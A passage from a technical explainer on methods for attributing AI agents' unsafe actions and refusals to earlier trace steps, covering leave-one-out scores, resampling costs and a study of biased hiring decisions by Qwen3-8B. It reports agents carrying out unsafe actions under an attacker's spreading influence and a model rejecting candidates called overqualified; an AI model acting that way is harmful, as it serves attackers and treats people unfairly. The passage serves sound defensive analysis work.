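| All | 1,349 | 0.369 | 0.537 | 0.379 |

Leave-one-out did better overall, but worse when the agent was doing what the user had asked. In those cases the main cause is usually the user's request, but the agent's later steps tend to repeat it, so removing the request changes little, as with sentence 1 in the trace about eggs. The incremental score credits the request when it first appears, before later steps repeat it.

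The last column shows that position explains a good deal of the performance. Always choosing the last component would beat the incremental score overall. Leave-one-out beats this rule in every row, but its success also depends heavily on how far the cause is from the target. For unsafe actions, it found 85% of the causes that came immediately before the target and 37% of those further back. For refusals, the figures were 95% and 45%.

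Some unsafe actions also had labels for the intermediate steps. The three components that leave-one-out ranked highest included 64% to 90% of the steps that carried out the action, depending on the source of the trajectories, but only 21% to 29% of the earlier steps through which an attacker's influence had spread. The steps that carry out an action already contain much of what the attacker introduced, which can make its origin harder to find.

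A language model produced the labels, with automatic checks and human review. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some trajectories have other plausible explanations. The scores therefore measure agreement with a reasonable account of the cause, which may differ from what influenced the agent. An analyst investigating an unsafe action would benefit from running both methods and examining early components that score high on the incremental measure but low on leave-one-out.

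### What resampling costs

Bogdan and colleagues' traces averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. With caching, deleting one sentence means reprocessing only the text after it, about 2,100 tokens on average. Leave-one-out on every sentence of an average trace therefore processes about 300,000 tokens.

For each sentence, resampling has the model write the text after it 100 times. The rollouts that keep sentence i also serve as the rollouts that replace sentence i + 1, so a full analysis takes about 14,400 rollouts and 30 million tokens, or about 100 times as much computation as plain deletion. The difference in time can be even larger, because a model processes existing text in parallel but writes new text one token at a time. Bogdan and colleagues reduced the computation by excluding from the analysis any sentences after the point where more than 98% of rollouts agreed on the answer.

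Measuring resilience requires resampling again each time the content returns. Searching for a minimal core requires more computation than plain deletion but less than the resampling methods. The search takes at most 55 tests for a ten-step trace and at most 10,440 for a 144-sentence trace.

To save compute, one can first resample every tenth sentence, which cuts the number of rollouts to about 1,400, and then resample more sentences in the stretches where the distribution of answers changes most. This can miss two nearby sentences with opposite effects. Plain deletion is a poor way to choose where to resample, because it gives low scores to planning sentences whose results appear later in the trace.

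To study a kind of sentence rather than a single trace, an analyst can spread the rollouts over many traces. Macar and colleagues did this with Qwen3-8B's decisions about whether to interview job candidates. For each version of a résumé, they generated 500 traces, resampled only once from each sentence, and grouped sentences with similar meanings. Sentences that described a candidate as overqualified pushed the model strongly towards rejection. Averaging over the many sentences in each group makes the estimates reliable, but it doesn't show which sentence decided a particular candidate's case.

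Resampling an agent's trajectory is harder because every rollout has to run the tools again. An analyst can safely rerun a file search but has to simulate an action such as a bank transfer, and the results then also depend on how closely the simulation matches the original environment.
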